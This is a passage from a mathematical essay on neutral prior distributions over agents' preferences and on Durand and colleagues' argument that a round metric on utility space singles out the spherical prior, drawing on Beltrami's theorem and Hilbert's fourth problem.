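The simplex prior treats the options alike and comes from independent utilities, but it lacks reversal symmetry because the exponential distribution is skewed. An exponential utility cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so the two lowest of three draws tend to be close together, with the highest further away. The prior therefore gives more probability to agents with one strong favourite than to agents with one strong aversion.

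The shapes in the plane show this too. Reversing all preferences rotates the plane by 180 degrees. A hexagon and a circle look the same after this rotation, but a triangle ends up upside down.

The upside-down triangle is also a neutral prior. It comes from imagining that the agent shares out 100 points of dislike instead of liking. Under this mirror image of the simplex prior, t exceeds 1/2 with probability 66.7% and exceeds 3/4 with probability 40%. Someone who knows nothing about the agent seems to have no reason to prefer points of liking to points of dislike, so the simplex prior is hard to defend as an expression of ignorance. Even if an observer believes that strong favourites are more common than strong aversions, the simplex prior sets the strength of that belief arbitrarily.

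Mixing the simplex prior and its mirror image in equal parts restores reversal symmetry. The chance that t exceeds 1/2 is then 50%, as under the cube and spherical priors. But the chance that it exceeds 3/4 is 27.1%, which differs from the chance under either of those priors.

### More than three options

With more options, the priors also differ in how they space the options from worst to best. If an agent ranks five options, the distance from the worst to the best consists of four gaps. For each prior, we can divide the average size of each gap by the average total distance.

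Under the cube prior, each gap takes up 25% of the utility range, so Abbas assigns the utilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to five options when only their ranking is known. Under the spherical prior, the gaps take up about 29%, 21%, 21% and 29%, so the best and worst options stand somewhat apart from the others.

Under the simplex prior, we can again use the light bulbs to find the average gaps between options. With five bulbs, the waits after the first failure have rates 4, 3, 2 and 1, so their averages are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. These are 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the total. Nearly half of the average distance from worst to best therefore lies between the best option and the second best.

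### What voting simulators offer

Software for simulating elections lets the user choose the prior. *Generators of Profiles*, the tutorial for Durand's voting simulator svvamp, calls the Spheroid model "an extension of the Impartial Culture to utilities" and the Cubic Uniform model "another one". svvamp also offers a Ladder model, which draws voters independently and treats the candidates alike, but its rankings do not follow the Impartial Culture because it allows ties.

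In the Cubic Uniform model, svvamp draws each utility independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, which is the cube prior on a different scale.

For its Spheroid model, svvamp draws each voter's utility vector uniformly from a sphere in the full m-dimensional space, then stretches or squashes the sphere in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). With a stretching factor of 0, the utilities sum to 0 and the model gives the spherical prior directly. Any other finite factor changes only the constant added to all of a voter's utilities, so the prior over preferences stays the same.

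The stretching factor exists because some voting systems use more information than a preference contains. In approval voting, each voter approves of as many candidates as they like, and preferences between lotteries do not determine how many that is. According to the documentation, stretching matters only for systems based on utilities, and for approval voting in particular. At an infinite factor, every voter approves of all the candidates or none. Two simulations can therefore use the same prior over preferences and still produce different approval votes.

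The pref_voting library offers a similar choice. Its *Generate Utility Profiles* describes one generator that draws utilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and another that draws them from a normal distribution with a randomly chosen mean and, by default, a standard deviation of 0.1. If a voter uses the same mean for every candidate, neither the mean nor the standard deviation affects that voter's preferences, and the result is the spherical prior. If the mean differed from candidate to candidate but was the same for all voters, some candidates would be more popular than others, and the model would no longer be neutral once the means were known.

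Researchers can also avoid relying on a single prior. *Optimal Voting* (2026) tests voting rules under several utility distributions. These include a uniform distribution and others that place voters and candidates at points in a space, so that a voter's utilities for different candidates are no longer independent.

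## What extra condition singles out the uniform measure on the sphere?

The cube, simplex and spherical priors all treat the options alike, so singling one out requires a further condition. Durand and colleagues found one by considering distances between preferences. If we define how far apart any two preferences are, we can also measure the size of a region of the utility space, and a uniform prior gives equal probability to regions of equal size. Their condition concerns two people who partly agree, one of whom gradually adopts the other's view. To state it, we need to know which preferences lie between two others, and that depends on how preferences relate to lotteries.

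### Preferences as directions

Suppose an agent swaps a sure trip to Bangkok for a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff. We can write the swap as (½, −1, ½), the changes in the probabilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. The entries sum to 0 for any swap between lotteries, because the probabilities in each lottery sum to 1. If the agent's utilities for the three cities are (0, 1, 3), the swap changes its expected utility by ½·0 − 1·1 + ½·3 = ½, so the agent prefers the coin flip.

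In general, let Δ be the difference between two lotteries. An agent with utility vector u likes the second lottery at least as much as the first exactly when

u·Δ = u₁Δ₁ + u₂Δ₂ + … + uₘΔₘ ≥ 0.

A preference therefore splits all possible swaps into two halves, and the swaps that leave the agent indifferent form the border between them. Once we subtract its average, the utility vector points at right angles to that border, as in the triangle of lotteries over three holidays. Each utility vector assigns a number to every difference between lotteries, a relation mathematicians call a *duality*.

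The duality also explains why adding a constant to every entry of u doesn't affect preferences. The constant changes u·Δ by a multiple of the sum of the entries of Δ, which is 0.

### What two agents agree on

Suppose one agent has utilities (0, 1, 3) for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and another has (3, 0, 1). If we combine their preferences by adding the two vectors, the result depends on which vectors we use to represent them. Twice the first plus the second is (3, 2, 7), which makes Cardiff the best holiday. The first plus three times the second is (9, 1, 6), which makes Amsterdam the best. Both results are equally legitimate, because multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the preferences they represent.

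Durand and colleagues accept all the answers. They define the *sum* of a set of preferences as all the preferences that result from adding, in any proportions, vectors that represent members of the original set. The addition can leave out some or all members, so the sum includes the original preferences and total indifference.

Under this definition, a preference belongs to the sum exactly when it respects every unanimous comparison (their Theorem 3). This means that if all the agents in the set like lottery M at least as much as lottery L, an agent with this preference does too.

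The two agents above both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, and so do the agents at (3, 2, 7) and (9, 1, 6). The original two also agree about some gambles. For example, both prefer a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff to a sure trip to Bangkok, since the swap (½, −1, ½) raises the first agent's utility by ½ and the second's by 2. A third agent, with utilities (0, 0.9, 1), also prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, the only pair of holidays the first two rank the same way. But it prefers a sure trip to Bangkok to the coin flip, so it does not belong to the sum.

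If a swap gives every agent in the set a gain of at least 0, it also gives a gain of at least 0 to any agent whose utility vector is a sum of theirs with positive weights. This proves one half of the claim. For the other half, note that these sums form a cone with its tip at the origin. If a vector v lies outside the cone, some flat boundary through the origin has the whole cone on one side and v on the other. The direction at right angles to this boundary is a swap that every agent in the set accepts and an agent with utility vector v rejects. This swap may be too large to be the difference between two actual lotteries, but a small enough multiple of it always is, because one can start from the lottery that gives all options equal chances and shift the probabilities slightly.

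This argument works for any finite set of agents. With infinitely many, the cone may not contain all of its boundary, and preferences on the missing boundary respect every unanimous comparison without belonging to the sum. The rest of the theory needs only two agents at a time.

For two agents with different preferences that are not exact opposites, the sum without total indifference is the *unanimity segment*. As we add more and more of the second agent's vector to the first's, the result swings from one direction to the other within the plane that contains both. On the sphere it traces the shorter arc of the great circle through the two preferences. (A great circle is a circle that a plane through the centre cuts out, such as the equator.)

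Exact opposites behave differently because they still agree on which lotteries are equally good. Suppose one agent cares only about getting Amsterdam and the other only about avoiding it. Both are indifferent between any two lotteries with the same chance of Amsterdam. The only preferences that keep all these ties are the two agents' own and total indifference, so no segment joins them.

### Distance on the utility space

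A *Riemannian metric* is a rule that gives the length of every very small step in a space, at every point and in every direction. The rule has the form of Pythagoras's theorem with adjustable coefficients. In two dimensions, a step with components dx and dy has squared length E·dx² + 2F·dx·dy + G·dy², where E, F and G can vary smoothly with position. Adding up the lengths of the small steps along a path gives the path's length, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

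A *geodesic* is a path that takes the shortest route between any two of its points that are close enough together. The geodesics on a flat plane are straight lines, and those on a globe are great circles. An *isometry* moves the points of a space without changing the distance between any two of them, as a rotation of the globe does.

The *round metric* on the utility space comes from representing each preference by its vector with sum 0 and sum of squares 1. These vectors form a sphere, and the round metric measures distances along its surface in the ordinary way. Theorem 5 of Durand and colleagues singles out this metric for four or more options, using two conditions:

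1. Every unanimity segment is part of a geodesic.
2. Every relabelling of the options is an isometry.

When total indifference is excluded from the utility space, a Riemannian metric on that space meets both conditions if and only if it is a positive multiple of the round metric. This is false with three options, because distances along the cube edges also meet both conditions.

The second condition extends the idea of treating the options alike from probabilities to distances. Swapping the names of Amsterdam and Bangkok should not change the distance between two agents.

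Durand and colleagues motivate the first condition with an example in which Betty persuades Alice, whose preferences move continuously from her own to Betty's. Unless Betty argues "in a quite convoluted way", it is reasonable to suppose that Alice's preferences follow a shortest path and that she never gives up a comparison on which the two agreed from the start. By Theorem 3, only preferences on the unanimity segment keep all these agreements, so the shortest path should run along that segment.

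Durand (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, gives a numerical example. Alice has utilities (−10, 0, 1, 2) for four candidates and Betty has (10, 0, 1, 2), so they disagree only about the first candidate. Every weighted sum of the two vectors represents the same preference as (x, 0, 1, 2) for some x between −10 and 10. As Alice moves along the unanimity segment, her opinion of the first candidate therefore rises steadily relative to the other three, and she always prefers the fourth candidate to the third and the third to the second. If she instead passed through (0, 0, 3, 2), she would for a while prefer the third candidate to the fourth, although neither she nor Betty did at the start.

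Alice and Betty agree on some choices between lotteries that give the first candidate different chances. Suppose a swap takes 50 percentage points of probability from the second candidate and gives 45 to the fourth and 5 to the first. This raises Alice's expected utility by 0.4 and Betty's by 1.4, so Alice should keep accepting the swap all along the path. Durand concedes that real people might stray from such a path, and claims only that a path is not direct if it leaves an agreement and later returns to it.

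The story specifies which paths are shortest but not how long they are. For example, it leaves open whether moving x from −10 to −9 is a bigger change of mind than moving it from 0 to 1. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that the shapes of the shortest paths and the relabelling condition together determine all the lengths up to a common factor.

### Why the metric must be round

The round metric meets both conditions because its geodesics are great circles, unanimity segments are arcs of great circles, and relabelling the options only rotates or reflects the sphere. The hard part is to show that no other metric meets them.

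Durand and colleagues rely on a nineteenth-century theorem about maps. Papadopoulos (2013), in *On Hilbert's fourth problem*, traces it to an 1865 paper by the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami. Earlier work on maps had mostly tried to preserve angles or areas, but Beltrami wanted maps on which the shortest routes appear as straight lines. Kiosak and Matveev (2008), in *Complete Einstein metrics are geodesically rigid*, explain that Lagrange had already noticed one such map, the projection of half a sphere from its centre onto a plane. Any plane through the centre cuts the sphere in a great circle and the map in a straight line, so great circles become straight lines.

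Beltrami proved that a surface has a map of this kind only if its curvature is the same everywhere. The angles of a triangle with geodesic sides add up to 180 degrees on a flat plane, more on a sphere and less on a saddle. The curvature at a point is the excess over 180 degrees per unit of area for very small triangles there.

The utility space has a map of this kind too. We can represent each agent that prefers option 1 to option 4 by the utility vector that gives option 1 utility 1 and option 4 utility 0. With four options, this vector has the form (1, x, y, 0), so we can plot the agent at the point (x, y) of a plane. Any weighted sum of (1, x, y, 0) and (1, x′, y′, 0) represents the same preference as their weighted average, so unanimity segments are straight on this map. If they are also geodesics, Beltrami's theorem applies and the curvature is constant over this half of the sphere.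 Maps based on other pairs of options cover the rest, and because the maps overlap, the curvature is the same on all of them.

With five or more options, the utility space has at least three dimensions, and *Funk and Hilbert geometries from the Finslerian Viewpoint* (2013) proves Beltrami's theorem using curvature. In such a space, one measures curvature separately for each two-dimensional slice through a point, with one direction marked in the slice. Under a Riemannian metric, the curvature depends only on the slice, and if the geodesics are straight on some map, it depends only on the marked direction.

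For any two slices through the same point, there is a third slice that contains a direction from each. Because it shares a direction with each of them, it has the same curvature as both. So all slices through a point have equal curvature. Schur's lemma then shows that the curvature is also the same at every point.

With four options, the utility space is a surface, which has only one slice at each point, so this argument doesn't work. *Beltrami's theorem via parabolic geometry* (Eastwood, 2017) gives a proof for surfaces. It constructs a quantity from the rates at which the curvature changes in different directions, and shows that this quantity must be zero wherever a map can straighten the geodesics. The curvature therefore can't change from place to place.

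Durand and colleagues point out that if a space with the shape of a sphere has constant curvature, that curvature must be positive. In the utility space, all the geodesics that leave a preference meet again at its exact opposite. If the curvature were zero or negative everywhere, two geodesics that left a preference in slightly different directions would keep moving apart.

A sphere-shaped space with constant positive curvature is identical to the standard round sphere, except possibly in size. This doesn't finish the proof, because preferences could still be matched to the wrong points on the sphere. Similarly, a map printed on a rubber sheet and stretched over a globe takes on the globe's geometry, but it may show places too close together in one region and too far apart in another.

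The first condition limits how the rubber can stretch. The copy has to turn great circles on the standard sphere into the great circles formed by unanimity segments. By a classical theorem of projective geometry, a one-to-one correspondence that turns lines into lines comes from a linear map, so the only possible distortions are uniform stretches, squashes and shears of the space around the sphere. The distance between preferences therefore comes from some *inner product*, a generalisation of the dot product u·v that is used to calculate lengths and angles. One example is 4u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + u₄v₄, which counts the first option four times as heavily as each of the others.

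The relabelling condition settles which inner product it is. Consider four agents, each of whom likes one of the four options and is indifferent between the other three. After we subtract the averages, their utility vectors are v₁ = (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) and the three rearrangements of it, v₂, v₃ and v₄. Write ⟨u, v⟩ for the unknown inner product. Since relabelling can turn any of these agents into any other, ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ must be the same number c for all four. In the same way, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ must be the same number d for every pair of different agents. The four vectors add up to zero, so

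0 = ⟨v₁, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄⟩ = c + 3d,

and d = −c/3. Every utility vector with sum 0 is a combination of these four, so c fixes the whole inner product, and changing c only changes the scale. The ordinary dot product follows the same pattern, with c = ¾ and d = −¼. The unknown inner product is therefore a multiple of the dot product, and the metric is a multiple of the round one. Durand and colleagues put this step in terms of shapes: the vectors form a regular tetrahedron, or its equivalent in more dimensions, under both inner products.

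### What each condition contributes

The unanimity condition alone leaves many possibilities open. Kiosak and Matveev describe an example of Beltrami's that applies any invertible linear map to the space around a sphere and then pushes every point back onto the sphere. Planes through the centre stay planes through the centre, so great circles stay great circles, but the distances between points change. Only certain spaces allow this. Matveev reports in *Closed manifolds admitting metrics with the same geodesics* that the geodesics determine the metric up to scale on a surface like that of a doughnut with two holes, but not on a sphere.

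For surfaces, Eastwood gives a formula for all metrics whose geodesics are straight lines on a given flat map. The formula has six free constants, so with four options the relabelling condition has to remove five of them, leaving only the overall scale.

The unanimity condition by itself doesn't make the prior neutral between options. Suppose we drop the relabelling condition and use the inner product that weights option 1 four times as heavily as each of the others. The agent that cares only about option 1 is then 122.5 degrees from the agent that cares only about option 2, which is 93.8 degrees from the agent that cares only about option 3. The uniform measure for this metric would give option 1 a 14% chance of being an agent's favourite and each of the others about 29%.

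The relabelling condition alone allows many other metrics. We can start with the round metric and stretch all small steps near each preference by a factor that may vary smoothly over the sphere, as long as relabelling the options doesn't change it. Relabellings are still isometries, but the shortest paths now bend away from the stretched regions. These regions also count as larger, so the uniform measure gives them more probability. With a suitable factor, any neutral prior with a smooth, positive density is the uniform measure for some metric. The relabelling condition therefore only ensures that the prior is neutral, and we need the unanimity condition to choose between neutral priors.

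The theorem's assumptions imply reversal symmetry, because swapping every point on a round sphere with its opposite is an isometry. An observer who believes that strong favourites are more common than strong aversions must therefore reject either one of these assumptions or the step from distance to probability.

The relabelling condition constrains the inner product less in an extension from Durand's thesis. To model approval voting, the thesis adds an imaginary candidate who is on the borderline of the voter's approval, and gives this candidate utility 0. The vectors (3, −1, −3) and (1, −1, −2) then represent different preferences, because a voter with the first prefers an even gamble between the first two candidates to the imaginary one, while a voter with the second is indifferent. Since the imaginary candidate has a special role, relabelling can rearrange only the real ones. An inner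 product that treats the real candidates alike then has one free number besides its scale, which is the weight it gives to a voter's average utility relative to the differences between candidates. The stretching factor in Durand's voting simulator sets this number.

### Angles between agents

To find the round distance between two agents, subtract from each utility vector its own average. If u′ and v′ are the results and |u′| and |v′| are their lengths, the distance is the angle

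d(u, v) = arccos( u′·v′ / (|u′| |v′|) ).

The expression in the brackets is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of utilities. Adding a constant to a list or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is the same whichever vectors represent the two preferences. Agents whose utilities are perfectly correlated have the same preferences and are 0 degrees apart, agents whose utilities are uncorrelated are 90 degrees apart, and agents with exactly opposite preferences are 180 degrees apart.

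The agent at (1, 0, 0, 0) cares only about option 1, and the agent at (0, 1, 0, 0) cares only about option 2. The dot product of their u′ and v′ is −¼ and both squared lengths are ¾, so their correlation is −1/3 and they are about 109.5 degrees apart. This is the angle between the lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to two of its corners. The agents at (3, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 1, 0), which differ only over which of two good options is better, have a correlation of 0.8 and are 36.9 degrees apart.

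We can also use the formula to answer the question left open by the story of Alice and Betty. Alice moves 161 degrees in total as her utilities go from (−10, 0, 1, 2) to (10, 0, 1, 2), and she covers most of that distance while she values the first candidate about as much as the others. As x rises from −10 to −9, she moves less than one degree, because she still mainly wants to keep the first candidate out. As x rises from 0 to 1, she moves 31 degrees, and the first candidate goes from level with her least favourite of the other three to level with the middle one.

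### From distance to probability

A Riemannian metric gives every region of a space a size, which is length on a circle, area on a surface and volume in higher dimensions. The utility space has a finite total size, so dividing the size of each region by the total gives a probability measure, called the uniform measure for that metric. Theorem 5 does not fix the scale of the metric, but changing the scale multiplies every size by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. With four or more options, the two conditions therefore lead to a single probability measure, the spherical prior.

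Durand and colleagues give two other descriptions of this measure in their Proposition 8. It is the only probability measure that gives equal probability to all balls of the same radius, where a ball is the set of preferences within a certain distance of a given one. It is also the only probability measure that every isometry of the round metric leaves unchanged.

So if we compare two preferences by the probability of equal-radius balls around them, they always tie under the uniform measure. With four options, the preferences within 30 degrees of any given agent have probability 6.7%, and those within 60 degrees have probability 25%. The correlation between that agent and one drawn from the uniform measure is then equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. With more options, the correlation is more often close to 0, and for ten options it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3.

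The second description relies on symmetry under all rotations and reflections of the sphere, but treating the options alike justifies only those that relabel the options. The rest must be justified by the unanimity condition, together with the decision to make probability proportional to size.

A modeller can sample from the spherical prior over any number of options, m, by drawing m independent normal numbers, subtracting their average from each and dividing the resulting vector by its length. Suppose the draws for four options are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 1.6. Their average is 0.3, and subtracting it gives (0.2, −1.5, 0, 1.3). The length of this vector is about 1.99, and dividing by it gives roughly (0.10, −0.75, 0.00, 0.65). An agent with these utilities likes the fourth option best and the second least. Subtracting and dividing do not change the agent's preference, so a simulation that only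 needs choices between lotteries can use the original draws. To simulate a polarised electorate, a modeller can give preferences near some chosen point a higher density relative to the uniform measure.

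## Which steps of the uniqueness argument can be refused?

The argument for the spherical prior assumes that there are at least four options, that all options are interchangeable, that the metric is Riemannian, that its geodesics follow the unanimity segments, and that probability is proportional to size. An observer who refuses any one of these assumptions can end up with a different neutral prior.

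### Three options

With three options the utility space is a circle, and there the condition on geodesics doesn't rule out any way of measuring length. Only two paths join any two points of a circle without turning back. Both are part of a geodesic however we measure length, because a path that never turns back is the shortest route between any two of its points that are close together. Only the relabelling condition remains, so we can stretch one part of the circle and shrink another, provided that we do the same at all the relabelled points.

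Durand and colleagues point out that lengths along the cube's edges therefore meet both conditions. Lengths along the sides of the simplex prior's triangle do too, so the cube, spherical and simplex priors are each uniform under some admissible metric.

The story of Alice and Betty requires slightly more than the theorem does, because the unanimity segment must be a shortest path and not merely part of a geodesic. If Alice and Betty hold almost opposite preferences, the segment between them covers almost half the circle, and it is a shortest path only if its length is at most half the total. The same must hold for two agents on the other side of the circle. So whenever we cut the circle at two opposite preferences, both halves must have the same length, which is possible only if opposite regions have equal length. This condition, called reversal symmetry, excludes the triangle but not the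 cube edges.

A defender of the circle can appeal to a fourth option. The spherical prior over four holidays comes from four independent normal utilities, and someone who accepts it can ignore one holiday. The remaining three utilities give the even spread around the circle. The exception then matters only to an observer who thinks a fourth option was impossible, or who lets its presence change the odds for the other three. But dropping an option from the cube prior over four options also gives the cube prior over three, so this reply helps only if the theorem's other assumptions hold.

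### Measuring distance by disagreement

Durand and colleagues give little reason for choosing a Riemannian metric beyond "a natural desire" for a smooth space. Other distances are easier to interpret. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (2013) defines the distance between two people as the probability that they rank a randomly chosen pair of outcomes differently. If the outcomes were only the options, any two agents with the same ranking would be at distance zero. But we can use pairs of lotteries instead, the setting in which *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) compares preferences.

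The *disagreement distance* D(u, v) is the probability that agents u and v choose differently from a random pair of lotteries. If Δ is the swap from the first lottery to the second, the agents disagree when u·Δ and v·Δ have opposite signs. We assume that ties have probability zero and that swaps can point in any direction.

Suppose u and w disagree about a pair of lotteries. A third agent v must side with one of them and so disagrees with the other. Therefore

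D(u, w) ≤ D(u, v) + D(v, w).

The right-hand side is larger only if v sometimes chooses one lottery when u and w both choose the other. An agent on the unanimity segment never does this, so distances add up exactly along the segment, and no path between its ends is shorter. An agent off the segment disagrees with both u and w on some range of swaps, so any path that leaves the segment is strictly longer.

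If relabelling the options does not change the probability of drawing any given pair of lotteries, it does not change D either. So the disagreement distance meets both of the theorem's conditions for every neutral way of drawing lotteries.

The round metric is one special case, which arises when all directions of Δ are equally likely. The component of Δ in the plane that contains u and v (with their averages subtracted) is then also equally likely to point in any direction. The agents disagree when that component lies in either of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between u and v, so the disagreement distance is that angle divided by π.

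Directions are not equally likely if we draw both lotteries uniformly from all lotteries. Let s be the probability that a swap moves from some options to others, which is half the sum of the absolute values of the swap's entries. The first lottery must give each losing option at least as much probability as that option loses. These minimums add up to s, so only 1 − s is left to divide freely. The possible first lotteries therefore form a copy of the whole simplex, scaled by 1 − s. A simplex of lotteries over m options has m − 1 dimensions, so the copy's volume is proportional to (1 − s)^(m − 1). *The Bézout inequality for mixed volumes characterizes simplices* (2026) restates the known result that simplexes are the only convex bodies whose overlap with a shifted copy is always a smaller copy of the body itself.

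Now write Δ = r·e, where e has length 1, and let S(e) = |e₁| + … + |eₘ|, so that s = r·S(e)/2. Adding up over all lengths r gives

density of e ∝ ∫ (1 − r·S(e)/2)^(m − 1) r^(m − 2) dr ∝ S(e)^−(m − 1),

where r runs from 0 to 2/S(e). The last step replaces r by s, which takes out the factor (2/S(e))^(m − 1) and leaves an integral that does not depend on e.

With four options, a trade between two single options has direction (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and S = √2. A trade of two options against the other two has direction (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and S = 2. The density at the first direction is therefore (2/√2)³ ≈ 2.8 times the density at the second.

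With three options, this distance is a third of the distance along the cube edges. An agent with utilities (0, t, 1) is indifferent to the swap (1 − t, −1, t). As t goes from 0 to 1, this swap moves at a constant speed along one side of a regular hexagon, and when the density is proportional to S(e)^−2, equal lengths of that side have equal probability. So agents with utilities (0, t, 1) and (0, t′, 1), whose distance along the cube edge is |t − t′|, disagree with probability |t − t′|/3. The counterexample for three options is therefore less artificial than it looks, because distance along the cube edges measures how often two agents would choose differently.

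With four options, the agent that cares only about option 1 disagrees with the agent that cares only about option 2 on 60% of uniformly drawn pairs. The angle between their preferences, divided by π, is 60.8%, so it nearly matches the disagreement rate when preferences are this far apart. The two differ more when preferences are close together. Turning an agent's preference by a small angle changes its choices nearly one and a half times as often if it likes one option and is indifferent between the other three as it does if it likes two options equally and dislikes the other two equally.

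### Hilbert's fourth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for all geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths. Our question is a case of his, because unanimity segments are straight on the flat maps of the utility space. Beltrami had already settled the Riemannian case, as Papadopoulos describes. Herbert Busemann, who worked on the problem for some fifty years, called Beltrami's result "a Riemannian theorem without a simple analogue in more general spaces". He thought Hilbert had not realised how immense the number of other solutions was.

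Busemann presented a general way of constructing such distances in 1966. His construction assigns a measure to the set of hyperplanes, which are lines on a two-dimensional map and planes in three dimensions. The distance between two points is the measure of the hyperplanes that separate them. The disagreement distance is of this kind because, on a flat map of the utility space, the agents indifferent to a given swap form a hyperplane, and two agents disagree about the swap when they are on opposite sides of it.

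Aleksei Pogorelov later proved that in two dimensions every continuous, symmetric distance with straight shortest paths comes from Busemann's construction. So with four options, any distance of this type is, up to scale, a disagreement distance for some distribution of swaps. In higher dimensions, the construction may need limits or measures that are negative in places.

*Periodic Solutions of Hilbert's Fourth Problem* (Álvarez Paiva and Barbosa Gomes, 2018) gives another part of Pogorelov's result, that a smooth metric of this type comes from only one smooth measure on hyperplanes. So the disagreement distance equals the angle divided by π only if the directions of swaps are uniformly distributed. An observer who gives up the Riemannian assumption must therefore choose among neutral distributions over swaps instead of neutral priors over preferences, and assuming uniformity is no easier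 to justify for swaps than for preferences.

Symmetry can narrow the choice much further in other spaces. Álvarez Paiva and Barbosa Gomes consider smooth, symmetric metrics on flat space whose geodesics are straight lines. If such a metric is unchanged by every shift by a vector of whole numbers, then it is unchanged by every other shift too. The proof uses the fact that the infinitely many whole-number shifts carry most hyperplanes arbitrarily close to all their parallels. By contrast, relabelling m options can carry a swap to at most m! others, which leaves large gaps.

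Constant curvature can't simply replace the Riemannian assumption either. Li and Zhao (2025), in *Hilbert's fourth problem in the constant curvature setting*, explain that straight geodesics and constant curvature are equivalent for Riemannian metrics. For *Finsler metrics*, which measure small steps by a more general rule than Pythagoras's theorem, neither property implies the other. In 1996–97 Robert Bryant constructed a non-Riemannian metric on the sphere that has both properties. Under Bryant's metric, the distance from one point to another can differ from the distance back. This would be odd for a measure of disagreement, but not for a measure of how hard it is to persuade someone.

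The remaining case for a Riemannian metric is simplicity. Pythagoras's rule is the most familiar way to measure small steps, and if we assume it, the two conditions determine the metric up to scale. This is a good reason to use the round metric as a standard measure of distance, but a weak reason to base bets on it, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's desires has no evidence that differences between desires follow Pythagoras's rule.

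### What the persuasion story supports

Durand and colleagues assume that Alice's preferences follow a shortest path and that she keeps every agreement with Betty along the way. The second assumption alone puts her on the unanimity segment, and it requires no notion of distance. Someone could accept this assumption as a description of good argument and still have no view about which paths are short.

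Persuasion that seems straightforward can also move a person's utilities off the segment. Suppose Alice's utilities for four candidates are (0, 1, 2, 5) and Betty's are (3, 4, 2, 5). Both prefer the second candidate to the first. If Betty persuades Alice about the first candidate before the second, Alice's utilities temporarily become (3, 1, 2, 5), and she prefers the first candidate to the second.

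Whether the path through (3, 1, 2, 5) is a detour, as Durand would call it, depends on how we measure length. If we keep this utility scale and add up the changes in each candidate's utility, that path and the straight one both have length 6, just as two routes between the same street corners can be equally long in a city with a rectangular grid.

The story works much better if the distance between Alice and Betty is how often they would choose differently. We can then prove, rather than assume, that paths that keep all their agreements are shortest. But most such disagreement distances are not Riemannian when there are four or more options. So the clearest reason for accepting the condition on geodesics does not support the assumption that the distance is Riemannian, which is what makes the condition so powerful.

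### From size to probability

An observer who accepts the round metric still needs a reason to give equal probability to regions of equal size. Durand and colleagues write that a space with a metric also has a "natural probability measure". But the metric only describes how much preferences differ, not how common they are. Similarly, a map gives the area of every country, but using those areas to guess where a stranger lives requires a further assumption.

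Durand and colleagues themselves use the round metric to define priors that are far from uniform. Their main example is the *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, whose density at a preference u is proportional to e^(κ u·p), where u and p are vectors whose entries sum to 0 and whose squared entries sum to 1. The distribution is centred at p, and κ sets how tightly it clusters there.

With four options, we can make a neutral prior from it by mixing four such distributions in equal parts, one centred on each of the four agents that care about getting just one option. If κ is 3, the density at an agent with one favourite and three tied options is about 2.6 times the density at its exact opposite. An observer who thinks strong favourites are more common than strong aversions can use this prior and still accept every part of Theorem 5, since the theorem is only about distances. Moving from distance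 to probability is harmless if the probabilities only serve as a standard for comparison, but using them to place bets needs a separate argument.

Without a Riemannian metric, volume can also be defined in more than one way. A Finsler geometry has no canonical volume, and the classical choices include Busemann's definition, Holmes and Thompson's, and two by Gromov (Assouline, Besau and Werner, 2026, *Illumination Bodies in Projective Geometries*). Busemann's definition gives very small balls of equal radius equal volume. *What is wrong with the Hausdorff measure in Finsler spaces* argues against it and describes the Holmes–Thompson volume as "rapidly becoming the uncontested definition".

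For the disagreement distance, the Holmes–Thompson volume gives a prior that is easy to sample. With four options, one draws two random pairs of lotteries. In general, exactly two preferences are indifferent between the lotteries in each pair, and they are opposites, so one picks between them with a coin flip. If the directions of swaps are uniformly distributed, this procedure gives the spherical prior.

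If we instead draw the lotteries uniformly, the prior is about 2.1 times as dense at an agent with one favourite and three tied options as at an agent that likes two options equally and dislikes the other two equally. This ratio is roughly the square of the factor of 1.5 by which small distances differed, because area scales with the square of distance. Busemann's volume gives almost the same ratio. In this example, the choice of distance matters far more than the choice of volume.

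### One option that is unlike the rest

The theorem also assumes that relabelling can exchange any two options. Suppose the agent can take one of three holidays or stay at home. An observer who has no reason to distinguish between the holidays may still have reason to treat staying at home differently.

Durand's extension for approval voting has this structure, with the imaginary borderline candidate of utility 0 in place of home. Durand proves that for three or more real candidates, the two conditions leave only the scale and the stretching factor, ρ, free. One can sample from the uniform measure for a given ρ by drawing a number for each candidate independently from a normal distribution, subtracting the average of these numbers from each, and then adding back ρ times the average.

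As in Durand's simulator, preferences among the real candidates follow the spherical prior. This holds even for three candidates, because the imaginary one counts as a fourth option. But ρ strongly affects where the approval threshold falls. With three candidates, the probability that a voter approves of all of them or none is 25% if ρ is 1 and 50% if ρ is 2. It approaches 0 as ρ goes to 0 and 100% as ρ goes to infinity. In the holiday example, the probability that the agent would rather stay at home than take any of the three trips is half the probability of approving of all or none.

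Durand uses ρ = 1 in the thesis's simulations as an intermediate case between the two extremes, and it is also the default in SVVAMP. A voter's approval of one candidate is then independent of their approval of any other. If we instead treat the threshold as one more interchangeable option, Theorem 5 applies to all the options together, and ρ must be the square root of one more than the number of real candidates. With three candidates, ρ is 2 and the threshold lies above all of them a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth of the time when ρ = 1.

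Adding a best and a worst option takes us further from the sphere. In another of Durand's examples, Alice is at a road junction and can go northeast, southeast or west. The best direction she can conceive of is south and the worst is north, though neither is available. If we fix the utility of south at 1 and of north at 0, her utilities for the three roads are ¼, ¾ and ½, and the possible utility vectors fill a cube. Durand writes that this space has "an obvious natural geometry" and does not study it further. Spreading probability evenly over the cube's volume gives the cube prior.

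This construction requires every agent to have a best and a worst conceivable option. Durand notes that it fails for an agent who cares only about money and can always imagine winning or losing more. On a scale with infinite gains at 1 and infinite losses at 0, losing 5 coins, winning 10 and winning 20 would all have the same utility.

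## Do other principles of ignorance pick the same prior?

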